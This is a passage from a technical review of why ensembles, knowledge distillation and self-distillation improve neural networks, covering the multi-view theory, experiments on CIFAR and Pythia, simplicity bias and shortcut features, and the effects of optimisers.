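2. The ensemble responds to all four features, so its outputs for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1.
3. A student that has learned v3 but not v4 does not respond to the headlight, so its outputs are in the ratio 2 to 0.
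4. The hard label no longer has any effect, because the student already classifies the photograph correctly by a wide margin. The soft label still shows that the student's cat output is too low.
5. The update therefore raises the responses of the cat filters on this photograph. With many classes, the photographs on which the cat output is too low have little in common except v4, so the updates add up along v4.
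6. Once the student has learned v4, it can classify photographs of cats that show only v4.

Hard labels have the opposite effect on such traces. The photograph containing the headlight is labelled as not a cat, so any gradient the hard label still produces on the cat filters pushes them away from v4.

The traces have almost no effect on ordinary probabilities. If the ensemble's outputs are 10 and 0.5 and the student's are 10 and 0, the probability of the cat class is 0.000075 for the ensemble and 0.000045 for the student. Practitioners therefore divide all outputs by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 5, the two probabilities are 0.130 and 0.119, and the gap is about 370 times as large.

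The theorem uses a modified version of this method. It adds an extra term to the ordinary gradient step for the filters of class j:

η′ · (1/n) · Σ_i max(0, T_j(X_i) − P_j(X_i)) · ∇F_j(X_i)

T_j and P_j are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class j, computed at a temperature of log²K with a cap on large outputs. In this term, the gap between these probabilities replaces the example weight. The gap remains after the student classifies an example correctly, so the student can keep learning new views from multi-view examples.

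To reach an error of 0.001μ, the student must learn nearly all 2K views. Averaging several students should then bring no further gain, since each already has nearly all the views. On CIFAR-100, averaging ten distilled ResNet-34s still raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 for networks trained on hard labels. If the theory is right, the distilled students had learned many, but not all, of the views that a single network trained on hard labels misses.

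### Self-distillation as a two-member ensemble

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. The student is often more accurate than the teacher, which is surprising if it only copies the teacher's outputs.

In the theorem, networks F and G first train separately on the hard labels, and then F trains further to match G. With 100 classes, each network learns about 100 of the 200 views from the hard labels. Which views F learns is independent of which views G learns, so they share about 50 and together have about 150. F keeps its own views and learns those of G from the soft labels. It still lacks about 50 views, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the single-view examples, half as many as before it trained to match G. An ensemble of F and G would have the same error.

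In practice, the student usually starts from new random weights rather than from trained ones. Its starting weights still favour some views, and it learns others from the teacher. Allen-Zhu and Li tried both procedures and found almost the same accuracy. They also found that repeating self-distillation brought only very small further gains. The theory would predict diminishing gains if each round halved the remaining error.

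The explanation requires the student to imitate G imperfectly, because a student that matched G on every possible input would have the same error. In the theorem, the extra term can only raise the student's outputs, so it never pushes the student to unlearn a view that G lacks. Two recent papers are consistent with this explanation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reviews evidence that students agree with their teachers on test examples less than expected, and that closer agreement doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. If the teacher has a large gap, a student can have a much smaller one only if the two training processes differ substantially.

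### Assumptions that matter most

Only the self-distillation theorem needs balanced views, meaning that S1 and S2 are nearly equal. If v1 won in 80% of networks, F and G would miss the same view 68% of the time, and self-distillation would leave an error of 0.34μ. An ensemble of ten would have an error of about 0.05μ instead of 0.001μ. Balance requires more than equal total strength, because S also depends on how a view is spread over patches. With q = 4, a view with total strength 1 has S = 1 if it fills one patch, but 2·(1/2)⁴ = 1/8 if it is divided equally between two.

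The proof requires the power q to be at least 3. With q = 2, a 20% lead stays at 20%, so a network would learn both views at almost the same time. This requirement makes the proof less relevant to practice, since two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained behave roughly like the q = 2 case. Deeper networks may have a higher effective power, but the theorem does not cover them.

Single-view examples must also be scarce, or the network would learn the missing view from them. Ignoring logarithms, the proof allows a total of at most about K divided by the strength of the fainter view in those examples. With K = 100 classes and a strength of K^(−0.2), this is again two or three examples per class. If missing views explained all of an ensemble gain of 5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, μ would have to be about 10%, or 50 single-view photographs per class. The theorem's conditions therefore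 do not hold at the scale of the experiments.

### Rival accounts of ensembles

An older explanation of why ensembles help is that averaging reduces variance, the random differences between networks that result from noisy labels or unlucky training. Allen-Zhu and Li object that lower variance reduces the loss without necessarily reducing the number of errors. For example, the average of many networks that guess at random has a lower loss than each of them, but its accuracy is still no better than chance.

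They also trained networks on artificial inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions, with labels produced by other networks. Averaging ten networks made the outputs less variable but hardly changed the accuracy, even when 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that randomness in training and noisy labels are not enough for an ensemble to help. However, the multi-view account also involves variance in a broader sense, because a network's answer on a single-view example depends on its starting weights.

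In kernel models, ensembles help for a different reason. Each random start gives the model a different fixed set of features, and the ensemble can use all of them. If this were also true of ordinary networks, training several jointly should work at least as well as training them separately and averaging their outputs, and distilling the ensemble into one network should fail. Allen-Zhu and Li found both results in kernel models, but in ResNets joint training did worse than averaging, and distillation worked.

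### Rival accounts of distillation

Several explanations of why distillation helps do not involve missing views. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes work by Menon and colleagues in which soft labels help because they are less noisy than hard labels. If a blurred photograph has a 90% chance of showing a cat, its hard label is sometimes wrong, but an accurate soft label is always 90%. Noise reduction cannot explain the gain in the multi-view model, where every label is correct, but both effects could occur in real data.

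Another explanation is that self-distillation acts as regularisation. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty c on large weights, multiplies the fitted coefficient along each direction of the data by λ/(λ + c), where λ measures the variation in that direction. Training a student on the teacher's predictions with the same penalty applies this factor again, which reduces it from 0.9 to 0.81 when λ = 9c and from 0.1 to 0.01 when λ = c/9. Self-distillation thus suppresses directions with little variation, which helps if they are mostly noise. In the multi-view account, self-distillation instead adds features that the network had missed.

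*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that self-distillation can strictly improve ridge regression, and *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) shows that it can be the best spectral shrinkage estimator. The features in these models are fixed, so a gain from self-distillation does not by itself show that a model has learned new features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on CIFAR-10, self-distillation improved three of nine models with fixed features and made six worse, while it improved all six ResNets. We would not expect such a consistent difference from shrinkage alone, although the results may depend on how well each method was tuned.

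A more direct test is to count the features that students learn. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that a distilled student learned fewer features overall than a network trained without a teacher, and used fewer of them to classify an individual image. The paper concludes that the student combines a smaller set of features more effectively. The multi-view account instead predicts that the student learns more views. This prediction is compatible with the finding if the ordinary network's extra features fit accidental details of the training images, or if one internal feature of the student responds to several views. To check, researchers would have to test whether students do better specifically on images that show only one view.

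## Tests on real data and trained networks

The multi-view explanation of ensembles holds only if most real examples contain several views of their class and an ordinary network learns just some of them. Nobody knows in advance what the views in a photograph are, so researchers have compared the accuracies of ensembles and distilled networks with the theory's predictions, or looked for features inside trained networks.

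### Accuracy on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks for each of six ResNet designs. The table gives the test accuracy of three of these designs on CIFAR-100, in per cent. ResNet-34-2 is twice as wide as ResNet-34, meaning its layers have twice as many channels (filter outputs), and ResNet-28-10 is wider still.

| | ResNet-34 | ResNet-34-2 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, mean of ten | 71.66 | 77.01 | 81.51 |
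| Ensemble of ten | 76.85 | 81.48 | 84.69 |
| Networks trained jointly as a sum | 68.88 | 72.99 | 81.83 (four networks) |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 73.74 | 79.23 | 83.81 |
| One self-distilled network | 73.14 | 79.07 | 83.56 |
| Ensemble of ten distilled networks | 75.60 | 81.56 | 84.87 |

Ten jointly trained ResNet-34s have as many weights as the ensemble and learn from the same photographs, but their accuracy is 8 points lower. Extra capacity therefore cannot explain the ensemble's gain. The theory does not explain the effect of width. Doubling the width of a single ResNet-34 raised its accuracy by more than 5 points, slightly more than the gain from averaging ten networks of the original width. Under the theorem, however, a single network has an error of about μ/2 at every width the theorem covers.

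The distillation results have the predicted order but not the predicted sizes. In theory, a network distilled from a large ensemble gets nearly all of the ensemble's gain, and a self-distilled network gets about half. Across the six designs, distillation from the ensemble kept 40% to 84% of the gain. Self-distillation improved accuracy by 66% to 93% as much as ensemble distillation did, so one teacher gave most of the benefit of ten. Soft labels probably also help in ways that have little to do with missing views.

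Averaging ten distilled networks never beat the original ensemble by more than 0.2 points. We would expect this if the distilled networks got their extra features from the ensemble, since they could not get features the ensemble lacked. We would also expect it if they only matched the ensemble's predictions, so the result does not show that they learned views.

On CIFAR-10, where single networks were already much more accurate, ensembles added only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

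### Kernel models and Gaussian data

In kernel models, by contrast, joint training beat the ensemble in every case that fitted in memory. For one kernel version of a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the best of ten single models reached 31.90% accuracy, the ensemble 38.32% and the jointly trained sum 41.47%. Distillation from the ensemble gave 31.38% and self-distillation 27.64%, both below the best single model.

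On CIFAR-10, distillation from the ensemble improved two of nine kernel models, by at most 0.6 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the kernel models, because Allen-Zhu and Li judged them against the best of ten single models but judged the ordinary networks against the average of ten. This difference in baselines does not affect the contrast between joint training and averaging, but that contrast cannot show what ordinary networks learn.

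Averaging hardly changed the accuracy on the Gaussian inputs. In one case, a single network scored 92.1% and the ensemble 91.7%. The accuracy of single networks varied more across random starts than it did on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point instead of 0.1 to 0.4, so the networks did not lack randomness.

The ensemble's gain must therefore depend on the data. But Gaussian inputs differ from photographs in many ways besides lacking multiple views. A closer control would change only the number of views in each example.

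### Removing and averaging channels

Allen-Zhu and Li also used the channels of a trained ResNet to test for multiple views. They froze the network up to an intermediate layer and trained new networks on that layer's output. Some of the new networks received all the channels, some received only a fraction of them, and some received averages of groups of channels. The results below are for one ResNet-28-2, again in per cent on CIFAR-100.

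| Input to the new networks | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.12 | 79.63 |
| One eighth of the channels | 69.21 | 78.20 |
| Averages of eight channels | 68.85 | 72.90 |

Removing seven eighths of the channels lowered a single network's score by 7 points but the ensemble's by only 1.4. Averaging the channels reduced the input by the same factor and lowered a single network's score by about as much, but it lowered the ensemble's by nearly 7 points. In the widest network, with 320 channels, no single network or ensemble lost more than 2 points on average from either change.

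Allen-Zhu and Li regard the ensemble's resilience as strong evidence of multiple views. The single-network figures alone would be weak evidence, because a network whose 64 channels all carried copies of one view would also stay accurate after losing most of them. The growth in the ensemble's advantage from 3.5 to 9 points is more informative, because it suggests that networks with reduced inputs rely on different information, which averaging their outputs can combine. However, a channel need not correspond to one view or to a recognisable feature such as a wheel.

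Pictures of what networks respond to are easier to interpret but are weaker evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li show heatmaps in which ten ResNet-34s rely on different parts of the same cars. In *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influence a network's output. In different photographs of cars, it marked a wheel, a mirror, a headlight and a door. Li, Pan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the class has several views. But all four heatmaps came from a single ResNet-50, so the results also suggest that one network can learn several views of a class.

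### Counting features across networks

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tested the multi-view model more directly. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each on a random selection of 45,000 photographs, and reached an average test accuracy of 84.5%. They then compared the networks on the test photographs:

1. For each network, they recorded the activations of the last hidden layer and found the 50 directions along which these varied most (the principal components). These directions were the network's features, and they were enough to preserve its full accuracy.
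2. They put features from different networks in the same cluster if their values on the test photographs were strongly correlated, and treated each cluster as one feature.
3. They counted a photograph as containing a feature if the feature's value there, after rescaling, was in the top 10% of all values.

The second step extends a method from *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of independently trained networks. *Convergent Learning* found that some groups of neurons in one network closely resembled groups in another. Jiang and colleagues' 1,000 features formed 680 clusters, where there would have been 50 if all the networks had learned the same features and 1,000 if they had shared none. The exact number depends on the correlation threshold, but the networks clearly differed in much of what they learned.

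A few features were very common, and many others were rare. More networks learned the features that appeared in more photographs, which is consistent with the effect of frequency in the growth law. Part of this correlation may come from the method, though. A photograph counted as containing a feature if any network's version of it passed the threshold, so a feature found in 20 networks had 20 chances to be counted in each photograph. Networks with more features in common also made more of the same mistakes, as expected if missing features cause mistakes.

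One result contradicts the multi-view model, in which an example with all its views is the easiest to classify because every network has learned at least one of them. Jiang and colleagues found that the photographs the ensemble classified with the most confidence tended to contain the fewest features. These photographs were mostly typical of their class, while those with the most features showed unusual objects or viewpoints.

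They propose a different model, with common features and rare ones. In one of their numerical examples, an easy image contains 5 of its class's 20 common features, and a hard image contains 10 of its 180 rare ones. The network learns 7 of the common features and 3 of the rare ones. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise it guesses between two classes. An easy image has an 8% chance of containing no learned features, so accuracy on easy images is 96%. For a hard image the chance is 84%, so accuracy on hard images is 58%, even though they contain twice as many features.

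The model was tested by using it to predict how often two networks would agree. As predicted, merging classes of CIFAR-10 left the gap between agreement and accuracy at 4 to 5 percentage points, while dividing the photographs by blueness produced gaps of 5 to 10 points. This is modest support, since a difference in the number of rare features is only one possible explanation for the larger gaps. The model also assumes that networks learn features in proportion to their frequency, and does not derive this from gradient descent.

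The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because "feature" means something different in each model. A view identifies one class, but the most common features in the experiment appeared in many classes and were absent from only one or two, so a photograph with many of these features need not be a multi-view example. The method also finds exactly 50 features per network, so it cannot show how many views a network missed, and it cannot detect a view that all 20 networks missed. The finding still counts against the assumption that all views are about equally easy to learn.

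### Does more diversity help?

If networks learn different features, an obvious way to improve an ensemble would be to make its members differ more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles. They define the diversity of an ensemble by

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

They then added terms to the training objective that rewarded or penalised disagreement between the members' predictions. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks but worsened 61% of those of large networks. Most of the other ensembles did not change significantly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.49% with ordinary training and 70.16% with the strongest reward for disagreement. Penalising disagreement was usually harmless for large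 networks.

Abe and colleagues explain that large networks already classify most examples correctly and confidently, so disagreement among them on those examples can only do harm. Training cannot limit the disagreement to examples the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. They also found that the best ensembles consisted of the strongest individual networks, even though those networks made very similar predictions.

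These results are compatible with the multi-view account, in which all ensemble members should agree on a multi-view example even if they rely on different views. Disagreement in predictions is therefore a poor measure of how many views an ensemble has learned. The account also implies that networks gain less from averaging when they miss fewer views. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, averaging added 5.2 points for ResNet-34 but 3.2 for the more accurate ResNet-28-10. Other explanations also imply this pattern, since better networks have fewer errors left to correct.

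Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a case in which less accurate members make a better ensemble. They trained language models with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), repeating the text many times. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 3.57 for one model and 3.32 for an ensemble of eight. Enlarging a single model without limit would lower the loss only to an estimated 3.43. Very large ensembles did best when their members were trained for longer and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. This lowered the estimated limit of the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting may help the members learn different views.

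A single student distilled from the eight models reached 3.36, which they calculate is 83% of the ensemble's gain. Self-distillation also helped. They cite the multi-view theory as an explanation but do not test it, and two details differ from the theorems. First, the student learned from the original text mixed with new text generated by the teacher, whereas in the theorem it is trained on soft labels for the original examples only. Second, changing only the order of the training text gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. In the theorems, every step uses the whole training set, so all the variety must come from the starting weights.

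### When features form

In the multi-view theory, early training determines which views a network will learn. If real networks behave this way, most of a finished network's features should be recognisable after a small part of training. In Jiang and colleagues' ResNets, the rarest features became much less frequent during the first pass through the data, then changed little over the next 29 passes. The networks took longer to settle on the common features, learning many at first and dropping some later.

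More recent studies follow features through the training of language models, often using Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many stages of training (checkpoints). In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) examined seven checkpoints of two Pythia models with sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks describe a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The researchers matched features between checkpoints by comparing their activity on the same text. They counted a feature as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

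The smaller model had 51 persistent features, and 37 of them (73%) were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. In the larger model, 29 of 49 (59%) were present by then. About a third of the persistent features were weakly active before the first step, which resembles the head start that random weights give some views in the theory. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, although the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively.

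The 73% figure overstates how much was settled early. A feature that first appeared after step 40,000 could not be in four of the checkpoints, so the definition of persistent features excludes everything the model learned in the last 70% of training. The persistent features also made up only 2% of the 2,408 features active at the end. When Stecher and colleagues tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist, only 4 of their top 37 candidates did, though that is nine times the rate expected by chance.

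The text that activated the persistent features had largely settled by step 1,000, but their effect on the model's predictions kept changing. Replacing their final output directions with those from step 1,000 raised the smaller model's loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features. Most of the increase in loss from removing them came from 19 features with no clear meaning, many of which responded to fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, had almost no effect.

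Matching features between separately trained autoencoders is also unreliable, because autoencoders trained from different random starts find partly different features. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, avoid this problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use a similar method on activations and find that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, while more complex patterns emerge later. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also report that features representing particular concepts emerge at thresholds in both training time and model size.

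A model can learn a feature before its outputs show it. He et al. studied the readout, the final matrix that turns a language model's internal state into scores for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", a Pythia model at step 1,000 scored "is" above "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same internal state put "are" first, so the state already contained information that the early readout could not use. The readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In small models, a higher learning rate for the readout closed the gap between internal state and output sooner but hardly changed the final loss, so when an ability appears is a poor guide to how good the finished model will be.

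The language-model studies therefore support only a weak version of the claim that early training determines what a network learns. Some broad features form early and last, but many others form later. This does not refute the theory for image classifiers, because a ResNet that fits every CIFAR photograph has almost no gradient left from which to learn a view it has missed. In a language model, by contrast, most tokens still produce a sizeable gradient at the end of training. The smaller Pythia model's final loss of about 2.9 corresponds to a typical probability of only 5% for the correct next token.

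## Simple features against complex ones

The weak features discussed so far are small or rare. A large feature that appears in every example can also be slow to learn if it is complex, meaning the network has to do more computation to get the label from it. Suppose every input contains two numbers. The first equals the label y. The second is 0 for class −1 and either −1 or +1, with equal chance, for class +1. Either number alone determines the label exactly.

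In the gradient descent update rule, each example changes a filter's weight on a number in proportion to y times that number. For the simple number, this product is always 1, so the changes add up. For the complex number, it is 0 for class −1 and averages zero for class +1, so the changes almost cancel in early training. Frequency and signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) do not capture this difference. The complex number has p = 1, and making it larger would raise its SNR, but its product with y would still average zero. In this respect, it resembles a target with an information exponent above 1.

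Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn to rely on simple features even when complex ones predict the label as well or better. Gradient starvation is one cause of this bias.

### Slabs and joined images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data with features ranked by complexity. Each feature is one coordinate of the input, and its complexity is the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible using that coordinate alone. On a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a boundary with one piece separates them. On a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate over k separate intervals, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. A typical input had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and any one coordinate was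 enough to determine the label.

To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced a coordinate's value in each test example with its value from another example picked at random. This breaks the link between that coordinate and the label but leaves the rest of the input intact. They measured how well the network's outputs ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear coordinate lowered the score to 0.5. Randomising all the slab coordinates at once left the score at 1.0 and hardly changed the outputs.

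Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. So did a network with 2,000 hidden units when there were 249 complex features beside the simple one. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples, so the complex features were learnable. Simplicity is also relative, since the networks relied only on a five-slab coordinate when the others had seven slabs.

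Ensembles did not recover the complex features either, because their networks all relied on the same feature. In the multi-view model, by contrast, different networks miss different views.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with joined images. Every image in one class had a handwritten 0 from the MNIST collection above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car, and every image in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their outputs. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

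Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the joined-image experiment with a small fully connected network. Swapping the digits between the two classes raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. Training with the optimiser Muon did not get the network to use the photographs either. Yunis then retrained the network from scratch many times, each time blocking the strongest directions in the weight matrices from all earlier rounds. In late rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 60%. The network could therefore learn from the photographs, but it did so only after the blocking had removed most of the information in the digits.

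### Theorems for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues prove a version of their result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Each example contains the two numbers from the start of this section and d − 2 coordinates of Gaussian noise. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the simple number are about √d times as large as those on the complex one, up to logarithmic factors, and the weights on the complex number are still close to their starting size. The proof depends on the cancellation described above, as Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. It also uses the hinge loss, under which an example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches 1.

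*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general theorem. The paper defines simplicity bias without specifying the features. A network has the bias if it meets two conditions. First, its output depends almost entirely on a few directions in the input, so replacing the rest of the input with values from another example makes no difference. Second, a separate network could classify accurately from the rest of the input alone.

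They assume that the coordinates are independent once the class is known. One coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, and lies at a distance of at least γ from zero, where γ is 1 or more. None of the others can do so, though at least one of them separates the classes with several cuts. For an infinitely wide network with a suitable random start, they prove that if training converges, then under some technical conditions the output is proportional to

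φ(γ·x₁ + 1) − φ(1 − γ·x₁)

where φ is the ReLU and x₁ is the simple coordinate. None of the other coordinates appears, however many there are.

This is stronger than the results on slow learning because it describes the end point of training. The limiting network has the largest possible minimum margin m for weights of a fixed total size, and putting some of that weight on complex features would not increase m. Shah and colleagues instead describe such networks as having small margins, because they measure margin as the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which would be larger for a network that used every feature. Morwani and colleagues also found that networks trained on two collections of real photographs depended on only a few input directions.

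### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. A network may rely on a less predictive feature because it is more available.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that the properties a trained network favoured tended to be those that were easiest to recover before training. They made images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the upper layers of a network with random weights. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties both always predicted the label. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some layers, the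 neglected property became harder to recover than it had been before training.

In another experiment, 32-bit inputs contained an easy feature that a linear model could compute and a complex one that required computing an exclusive-or (XOR). The complex feature predicted the label correctly in 90% of examples. After training on 256 examples, a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature, even when that feature was correct in only 80%.

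In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied predictivity and availability separately. They made features more available by multiplying them by a constant, and less available by passing them through random network layers. The constant is the norm a in this report's notation, so only the random layers make a feature more complex. Both changes affected which feature the networks relied on more. When one feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and another had 0.85 but 64 times the norm, networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and much weaker in networks with linear activations.

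They also derive a preference for the larger of two equally predictive features in the NTK model of a ReLU network. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the kernel, and the preference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the experiments are better evidence.

The same preference appeared in images. A ResNet-18 was trained on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the class. It relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at classifying birds shown against the wrong background.

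In practice, availability cannot be fully separated from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. There is also no agreed measure of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on the number of linear pieces, the number of parameters needed, the frequency of the function, and the length of its shortest description, among others. These definitions tend to agree except in specially constructed examples.

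A feature's availability also depends on the architecture. Paren trained fully connected networks and small transformers on parity features, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among a hidden half of the bits is odd or even. More bits make the feature more complex. The transformers did better with noisy labels but worse with long parities. They also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

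### When a complex feature repays its cost

Marty and colleagues treat training as compression, which allows them to predict how much data a network needs before it switches from a simple feature to a complex one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), the total cost of a model is

C + n·b

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and b is the average number of bits needed to describe a label given the model's prediction. If the simple model has costs C₁ and b₁ and the complex one C₂ and b₂, the complex model becomes cheaper when

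n > (C₂ − C₁)/(b₁ − b₂)

In the XOR experiment, encoding each label takes an average of 0.72 bits given the easy feature, which is right 80% of the time, and 0.47 bits given the XOR feature, which is right 90% of the time. The XOR feature therefore saves 0.25 bits per example, or about 65 bits over 256 examples. If it took 500 more bits to describe than the easy feature, the switch to the XOR feature would come at about 2,000 examples. This simplified calculation ignores models that combine both features.

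Marty and colleagues estimate C for a feature by training networks on growing data sets in which only that feature is informative. They then add up how far the loss on each new example exceeds the final loss. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

Experiments on handwritten digits tested the predictions. The digit's shape indicated the class, the colour was a simple spurious feature, and a small watermark could be a more predictive but complex one. As the number of training examples grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one setting and from shape to watermarks in another. More data can therefore help a network drop a simple spurious feature, but still more can lead it to pick up a complex one. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed gradually while the theory predicts a sudden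 change. The predictions relied on learning curves from similar networks, so the test mainly shows that the speed of learning each feature alone predicts which one a network will use when both are present.

The n_k·SNR^q rule has a similar form. In both accounts, the examples that the easier feature cannot classify matter most. Suppose a simple feature is wrong on 100 of 1,000 examples and a complex one is always right. The complex feature saves 469 bits. Adding 9,000 examples that the simple feature gets right raises the saving only to 808 bits, whereas having ten times as many of both the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong would raise the saving to 4,690 bits. Similarly, under gradient starvation, a network that has learned one view learns another mainly from the examples that lack the first.

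The threshold in the SNR rule depends on a feature's size relative to the noise, not its complexity, so the rule would class the complex number from the start of this section as easy to learn. An ideal description length depends on complexity and hardly at all on size. Marty and colleagues' measurements would probably reflect both, since a network also needs more examples to learn a faint feature.

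The SNR rule also comes from a step-by-step analysis of training, while the compression account assumes that the network finds the shortest description. This difference matters because, as Paren's experiments show, more data favours complex features only if training lasts long enough for the network to learn them. With 10,000 training steps, a transformer learning an 18-bit parity reached 75.7% test accuracy from 8,000 examples but only 50.1% from 80,000. Its training accuracy on the larger set was no better than chance, so it had barely started to learn and could not have overfitted. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the larger set gave 100% test accuracy.

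### Imperfect simple features

The joined-image experiment may not reflect real data, because its digit predicts the label perfectly and real simple features rarely do. When the simple feature is perfect, b₁ − b₂ cannot be positive, so under the compression account no amount of data will make the network switch to the complex feature.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on bit strings in which a complex feature determined the label and a simpler spurious feature usually agreed with it. Even when the two agreed in 99% of examples, the remaining 1% was enough for the networks to eventually learn the complex feature completely. This generally took longer when the spurious feature was simpler, and the delay grew sharply above a certain level of agreement.

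Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the labels better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the other coordinates had seven slabs and could predict every label. The networks still relied only on the linear coordinate and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear coordinate could not classify. Networks trained without that coordinate reached 100% accuracy on new examples.

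Memorisation may explain why the two experiments disagree. Qiu and colleagues mostly used new examples at every step, so their networks could not memorise the exceptions. The exceptions therefore kept their full weight in training until the networks learned the complex feature. Shah and colleagues reused a fixed training set, which the networks could memorise. The two experiments also used different features, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of memorisation.

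The bias is harder to measure in ordinary photographs because earlier measures rely on carefully controlled data, as *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes. Şirin and colleagues split images into spatial frequencies so that they didn't have to name the features. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture. ResNet-50s trained on images of tissue, fabric and ground surfaces relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy on new images of the same kind rose by up to 10 percentage points. For tissue samples, it rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, the gain was only 0.6 points.

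Removing information cannot help a learner that already uses its input as well as possible, so the original networks had missed useful texture. This is good evidence that imperfect simple features can crowd out better ones in real images. But the texture may have been hard to learn because it was complex, because its amplitude was low, or both. Şirin and colleagues removed the low frequencies, which hold most of the energy in an image, and then rescaled the images, which amplified the remaining texture.

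## How the optimiser changes which features are learned

The growth law and the cut-off n_k·SNR^q describe plain gradient descent with small steps, in which every change to a filter is proportional to the gradient. Practitioners usually take larger steps or rescale the gradient, and either choice can change which features a network learns from the same data.

### Large learning rates

Lu and colleagues study a network with q = 2 on data with a weak feature in every example and a much stronger one in most. They use the squared loss and train on one example at a time. A filter of the example's own class then changes by

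w ← w + (η/R) · (1 − m) · Σ φ′(⟨w, x⟩) · x

The factor 1 − m replaces the logistic example weight. It becomes negative when the output overshoots its target, whereas the logistic weight is always positive.

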